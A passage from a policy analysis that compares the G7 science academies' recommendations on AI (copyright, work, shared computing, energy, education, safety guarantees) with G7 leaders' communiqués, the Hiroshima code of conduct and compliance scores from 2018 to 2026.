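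On copyright, the academies said in 2024 that the existing framework "needs an overhaul for the AI age", through legislation, self-regulation and independent oversight. They didn't say whether the overhaul should, for example, require developers to pay for the books and pictures they train on or let them train without asking permission. G7 members already differ on this. Japan's law broadly permits copying for data analysis, EU law lets rightsholders opt out of commercial uses, and American courts decide case by case whether a use is fair. An opt-out works only if authors know whom to refuse. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that signatories to a separate EU code for general-purpose models publish information about the web crawlers they use to collect data. A newspaper can use this information to block a crawler, but it doesn't help a novelist whose book is already in the training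 data.

### Work

In 2018 the academies wanted workers to share the gains from new technology through higher wages, better conditions and shorter or more flexible hours. They also wanted governments to support retraining. In 2019 they stressed that forecasts of the share of jobs AI would automate were highly uncertain, and wrote that it is easier to study the effect on existing jobs than to predict new ones. By 2024 they were confident that increasingly capable systems would have "a significant impact on labour markets".

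So far, the evidence from 2026 fits the academies' caution in 2019 better. In *No Widespread Displacement …* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

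By contrast, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada saw no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young people's hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. AI can't easily explain that decline, but a weak economy could, because it often hits beginners first. The three findings are compatible if AI has reduced openings for beginners in some occupations while other causes have reduced them more widely.

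If many of the people affected by AI were never hired in the first place, retraining workers who lose their jobs will not help them. The new apprenticeships that the academies suggested in 2019 would fit the problem better.

Their main proposal in 2024 was that governments consider incentives for AI that addresses unmet needs "rather than simply replacing humans in existing roles". Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) had similarly argued that businesses and policymakers have too much incentive to imitate human workers and too little to extend what those workers can do. But the same product often does both. A system that reads X-rays can serve a district with no radiologist or replace the radiologist in the next one. A government can hardly separate these uses through a tax break for the developer, but it can if it pays for the service, for instance by funding scans only where patients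 now wait months.

### Shared computing

The academies observed in 2024 that large AI systems need computing that is too expensive for most researchers. They called for wider access to high-performance computers and for intergovernmental research hubs. In 2025 they proposed a "CERN for AI". The member countries of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pay jointly for accelerators that few of them could afford alone.

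A hub that widens access divides its machines among many users, who might test existing models or train small ones for medicine or climate research. A laboratory modelled on CERN would use its machines for a few experiments too large for any university, perhaps including training a leading model of its own. The argument for such a laboratory is that public researchers could study the most capable systems without a company's permission.

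The comparison with CERN is weak. An accelerator can serve physicists for decades, whereas AI chips fall behind within a few years, so members would have to keep paying for new ones. CERN's budget is little more than a billion Swiss francs a year, while a single large AI data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars. CERN also publishes its results openly, which would be hard to combine with the academies' demand for democratic control over the release of powerful models. The access hub is less ambitious but much easier to justify, since many useful studies don't need the largest machines.

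### Energy

In 2024 the academies asked for efficient data centres in suitable locations and for AI techniques that use less energy. In their 2025 statement they claimed, without citing a source, that a ChatGPT query uses far more energy than a web search.

A common version of the claim is that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. In *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, De Vries (2023) divided a third-party estimate of ChatGPT's daily electricity use, 564 megawatt-hours, by 195 million requests to get 2.9 watt-hours per request. Google had estimated in 2009 that a search used 0.3 watt-hours.

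Later figures are much lower. In *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, published in February 2025, three months before the academies' statement, the research group Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for the average query without explaining the calculation. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, published that August, Google engineers measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to their chatbot, Gemini, including the energy used by cooling and idle machines. That is enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about a minute and a half.

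A short chatbot query therefore uses about as much energy as a web search did in 2009. Searches have probably become more efficient since then, so the academies could still be right that a chatbot query uses more. But "far more" is no longer a safe description of a typical query, though it is for long tasks. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025) estimated that o3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before answering, used more than 33 watt-hours on a long prompt.

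Data centres' total electricity use is a better reason for concern than the energy used by a single AI query. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and projects that their consumption will more than double by 2030. That growth is enough to support the academies' advice on siting and efficiency without the comparison between an AI query and a web search.

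### Public education

All four statements (2018, 2019, 2024 and 2025) recommend public education. The 2018 statement emphasises teaching every age group to check information, as a defence against disinformation. The 2019 statement calls for making citizens "AI-ready" through a broad school curriculum that includes the arts and humanities, and through public discussion to replace fantasy with evidence. The 2024 statement adds that people should be able to shape AI policy, and that schools should weigh the risks of using powerful AI in teaching.

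Nobody is likely to object to this, and the academies set no targets or budgets by which to judge it. The EU's experience suggests that making it binding is harder. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. The 2026 regulation requires companies only to take measures to support such learning, without guaranteeing any particular level of understanding, partly because the old duty burdened small firms.

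The academies' 2024 advice that people learn to identify AI-generated content also needs updating, because people find it increasingly difficult to tell such content from human work, according to the EU code. Learning to look for misshapen hands in a picture will help pupils little once generators draw hands correctly. It would be better to teach them to find out who first published the picture and to check its signature if it has one.

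## Whether G7 leaders took the advice

G7 leaders do not usually say whose advice they followed, so the main way to look for the academies' influence is to compare their statements with the leaders' texts. On AI, governments generally acted before the academies did, and the academies' more demanding recommendations hardly appear in the documents the leaders signed.

### The academies' own study

The most systematic comparison is the InterAcademy Partnership's *A comparative analysis of themes across S- and G-Statements* (2024), which CultureBase Consulting carried out. CultureBase collected 46 texts by the science academies and 76 by G7 and G20 leaders, all from 2013 to 2023. It identified 42 themes in them and recorded whether each was major, minor or absent in each year. A major theme was a headline topic or the focus of recommendations, while a minor one appeared only as context or an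 example.

The academies took up biodiversity and oceans before the G7 leaders did, but the leaders took up AI first. The study's chart marks AI in eight years for the leaders and six for the academies. If those years are consecutive and end in 2023, the leaders started in 2016 and the academies in 2018.

The 2016 date probably comes from the G20, because the study pools the two groups. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) counts no commitment on AI by G7 leaders before 2018. The G7 academies released their statement on the digital economy on 31 May 2018, nine days before the leaders published theirs. But that was too late to account for the twelve commitments in the leaders' text, which refers to declarations by G7 ministers in 2017 and earlier in 2018. Governments still acted on AI before the academies did, though by a smaller margin than the chart suggests.

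The coding also seems to have missed the academies' 2016 statement on brain research, which is in the study's library. That statement called for the development of AI based on the brain, which should count as at least a minor mention and would put the academies level with the leaders. This matters little to the question of influence, though, because a call to build a kind of AI is not advice on how to govern it.

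More generally, G7 leaders publish more texts than the academies do, and their communiqués cover subjects from fisheries to tax. The leaders are therefore likely to mention a new subject first, even if they have little to say about it.

The study acknowledges that it can show only correlation, yet it concludes that its data "points towards S-Statements being effective". That conclusion doesn't follow, because academies and governments both read the news and would have written about COVID-19 in 2020 without consulting each other. The academies' own network commissioned the study and has an interest in finding that their advice matters, so its favourable conclusions need more caution than its unflattering finding on AI.

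Where a recommendation is missing from the published text, CultureBase argues that governments may still have considered it in private discussions. This is surely true sometimes, but CultureBase interviewed nobody, and any group that has written to a summit could make the same argument. Interviews with a few former sherpas would be a better test.

Advice can take years to have an effect, which is a stronger reason for patience. The study found that quantum technologies had not become a substantial concern of the leaders by 2023, but in 2025, by Kirton's count, they made 21 commitments on quantum at a single summit. The study's period also ends before the academies' AI statements of 2024 and 2025, so only the leaders' own texts can show whether they took that advice.

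### Four recommendations at five summits

The table compares four of the academies' recommendations with the leaders' texts. "Already there" means governments had adopted something similar before the academies asked for it, and a dash means the academies had not yet made the recommendation. The Biarritz entries are based on the one AI commitment Kirton counts for that summit. The Évian entries cover the statements on growth and on minors, two of the nine documents the G7 Research Group lists for that summit.

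| Recommendation | Charlevoix 2018 | Biarritz 2019 | Apulia 2024 | Kananaskis 2025 | Évian 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guarantees before deployment | Already there, but weaker: research on "assurance" | Absent | Already there, but weaker: voluntary code | Weaker: voluntary code used "to foster trust" | Weaker: "impartial evaluations", for minors' safety |
| Shared international computing | – | – | Weaker: computing for "partners" | Weaker: computing for small firms | Absent |
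| Democratic oversight of open release | – | – | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | – | Absent | Weaker: "responsible" military use | Absent | Absent |

At Charlevoix in Canada, G7 leaders issued the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), in which they promised to promote industry research on safety and assurance, provide guidance on human intervention in AI decisions, and encourage voluntary codes of conduct for digital security. They also promised retraining and privacy protection, as the academies had wanted. They did not take up the academies' demand for algorithms that non-specialists can interpret.

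The French summit in Biarritz was a better opportunity to use the academies' advice, because they had finished a statement devoted to AI in May 2019 and the leaders did not meet until late August. Kirton records a single AI commitment from the leaders, which was to keep exploring ways to share research results and best practices and to bring international AI initiatives together. It contains nothing about provable safety or weapons.

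Five years later the leaders said much more about AI. In the *Apulia G7 Leaders' Communiqué* (2024), they supported a system for monitoring the voluntary code and sought to make "advanced computing" available to partner countries for their development. That aim is worthwhile, but the academies had proposed their research hubs for a different group, scientists who cannot afford large machines.

The Apulia leaders recognised the need for a framework for responsible military use of AI and encouraged more states to endorse two existing declarations. They wanted such use to comply with international humanitarian law, which is close to the academies' fallback position of 2019. However, states already have to obey that law, and the declarations are not binding. The outcome fell short of what the academies wanted, and of the ban on lethal autonomous weapons that Pope Francis requested in person at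 the summit.

The G7's *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025), issued in Canada, is mainly about getting small firms and public services to use AI. It recognises the pressure that AI puts on electricity grids, which had also worried the academies. It also commits to supporting small firms' access to computing, but this is far from the "CERN for AI" that the academies had proposed the month before. Even if the leaders had used that phrase, it would have been weak evidence of the academies' influence, because in February the European Commission had already compared its own investment plan to CERN.

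Kirton classifies 21 of the 24 AI commitments at Charlevoix as dealing with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the Kananaskis statement. The leaders were putting less emphasis on risks while the academies, over roughly the same years, were making stricter demands on safety.

At Évian the leaders briefly addressed the most capable models again. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and a group of cyber experts to share information. The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) supports industry's efforts to make the origin of content easier to identify, whereas the academies had wanted legally enforced standards.

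The call on minors also mentions "impartial evaluations" of AI models, the phrase closest to the academies' demand for independent checks. The stated purpose of these evaluations is to assess the models' impact on minors' safety, although *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes the phrase as though the leaders had agreed to evaluate models in general. Evaluating whether a chatbot harms teenagers is useful, but it will not establish whether a system can escape human control.

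The heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined a working session with the leaders at Évian, according to Bitter. Three days before the summit, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company had shut them down worldwide. Other members therefore came worried about losing access to American models. The academies' 2026 statements did not cover access to these models or their safety.

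The advice on open release is the clearest failure of the four, since the G7's digital ministers have mostly promoted openness. In May, in their G7 *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), they called openness a "cornerstone of technological leadership" and worked on clearer terms for its different degrees, though they also mentioned managing possible risks. Clear terms would make any later rules for "open" models easier to write and apply, since companies use the word for different things.

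### The Hiroshima Process

The G7's closest equivalent to the safety guarantees the academies asked for predates their request. At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI. On 30 October 2023, the G7 published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The academies cited this Hiroshima Process in their statement of April 2024.

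Even the plan to monitor the code came before the academies' statement. G7 ministers committed to it in Trento on 15 March 2024, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The leaders who endorsed the plan in Apulia that June were approving their own ministers' work, though a reader who knew only the April statement and the June communiqué could easily have credited the academies with it.

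Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks before and after release, partly through outside testing. They should also publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, and protect their models from theft. The code also covers labelling AI-generated content, where technically feasible, and protecting personal data and intellectual property. Much of this agrees with what the academies want. But the code sets no minimum level of safety. A developer could test a model, find a serious danger, describe it accurately and release the model anyway. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* describes the code as high-level principles rather than specific requirements.

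The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the monitoring. It tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries. Some of the organisations complained that questions were repetitive and worried about the confidentiality of their answers. The full system opened on 7 February 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that promised to take part in the first round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

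Each participating organisation describes its practices in its own words, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced 19 reports in the first round, and the total was 24 by late 2025, according to UDLAP, a Mexican university. A revised version, with a simpler process intended to help small and medium-sized firms, has been available since June 2026 (OECD, 2026). Organisations can report at any time and should update their answers every year. The OECD's next analysis will include those that used the new version by 1 September 2026.

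Publishing the answers has some value because journalists and rivals can compare them with a company's conduct. The academies wanted to put the burden of proof on developers, but taking part is voluntary. The OECD doesn't certify the companies it lists, and it warns that taking part doesn't amount to compliance with any other set of rules.

In *The G7 and AI Governance*, Maremonti (2024) saw the code as a temporary step towards possibly more binding rules, and warned that the process could stagnate unless the G7 turned its principles into concrete measures. The 2026 revision makes reporting easier but no more binding. Voluntary principles can still influence law elsewhere. Maremonti relays a report that EU officials said the drafters of the EU's AI Act drew on the Hiroshima Process.

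### Whether governments keep their AI promises

After each summit, the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, checks whether members have kept a selection of the commitments made there. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, then converts the average to a percentage, so partial compliance by every member would score 50%.

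By this measure G7 members do well on AI. Kirton reports average compliance of 92%, against 78% for all subjects since the summits began. For the Kananaskis commitments, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives 88% both for supporting AI in small firms and for using AI in energy systems. In each case six members complied fully and two partially. *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* (Scott, 2026) reports lower compliance on digital subjects more broadly, at 74% over 22 commitments.

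The 92% is based on only four commitments, one each from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023, and some were easy to keep. In 2021 the leaders said they would "aim to rally all partners" around their approach to AI, which a government can do by giving speeches. The 2018 commitment was about retraining, which costs money, and it scored 75%. For 2024 the group assessed a commitment on AI in the world of work. None of the AI commitments it has scored is about safety guarantees or autonomous weapons, so the percentages don't measure whether governments would keep such promises.

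The scores also count what governments did after a summit, whether or not the summit was the reason. Marconi's *From commitments to coordination* (2026) similarly lists InvestAI, the EU's plan to mobilise €200 billion, as a sign of progress since Kananaskis, although the European Commission had announced the plan four months before that summit.

The G7 Research Group also graded the Évian texts against a set of goals. It gave them a B for strengthening cooperation on AI risk assessment, based on the paragraph that asks finance ministers to discuss AI. The grade seems generous, because that paragraph only requests further discussions.

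Outside observers have sometimes credited scientists with more influence than the texts support. After Charlevoix, Research Money's *G7 leaders commit to STI concerns* reported that the leaders had committed to act on issues raised by the science, technology and innovation community, particularly AI and climate change. That community had been talking to ministers for more than nine days, and it is much larger than the academies.

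Other sources do not name the academies. Kirton's history of AI at the G7 credits the Canadian government and two Canadian computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but does not mention the academies' statements. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers thanked contributing groups representing business, technology companies, young people, trade unions and think tanks by name, but included Science 7 only under "among others".
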